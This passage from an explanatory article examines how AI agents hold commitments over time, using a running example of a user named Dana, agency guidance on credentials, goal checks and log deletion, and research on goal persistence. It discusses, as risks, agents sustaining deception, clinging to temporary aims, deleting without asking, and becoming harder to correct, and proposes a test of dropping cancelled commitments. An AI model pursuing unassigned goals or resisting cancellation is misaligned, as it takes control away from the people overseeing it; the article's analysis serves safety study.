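- Passwords and similar credentials should expire when the job is complete, and any authority that one agent passes to another should have an expiry time.
- Operators should compare the agent's active goals with the approved ones before it acts.
- A person should review any request to delete logs.

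This is sound advice for Dana's password and for the old database. It helps less with the message about the test copy, because nearly all of the recommendations aim to prevent or record wrong actions. The closest to a check for omissions is the recommendation to flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. That would catch a missed 18:00 deadline only if the monitor had a record of the intention and its due time.

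The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, Dana's company shouldn't give an agent access to its customer database at all.

The companies that sell agents give narrower guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic document when their scheduled tasks run, pause and expire. Dana can learn from this what a timer will do, but not which commitments need one or who should check the result.

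### The risk in better persistence

Better persistence would make agents more reliable at everything Dana has asked for, but it could also make an unwanted goal last longer. Menon and colleagues argue that agents' difficulty in holding a goal over long contexts currently limits the risk of sustained deception, and that more persistent agents may also be harder to correct. Arike and colleagues worry that an agent might come to treat a temporary aim, such as making money for a project, as permanent.

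These are arguments about what could happen, and the trading experiments don't measure deception. The limit they describe is weakening, since most newer models held their assigned goal under pressure. Keeping agents forgetful would be a poor safeguard in any case, because an agent that forgets an unwanted goal may also forget to ask before deleting.

An intention store gives an agent a lasting record that people can read, change and delete. A model that holds to its goals without such a record may be just as reliable, but it is harder to inspect. An agent with a store could still pursue an aim that isn't recorded there.

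To be useful, a persistent agent would need to keep its commitments but drop any that someone with authority cancels. Researchers could test both abilities by giving an agent 100 commitments, cancelling half of them before they fall due, and reporting the share of live commitments it kept and the share of cancelled ones it dropped. An agent that carried out all 100 would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second. This test covers only goals that people have assigned, so it can't show how long an agent would pursue a goal that nobody gave it.
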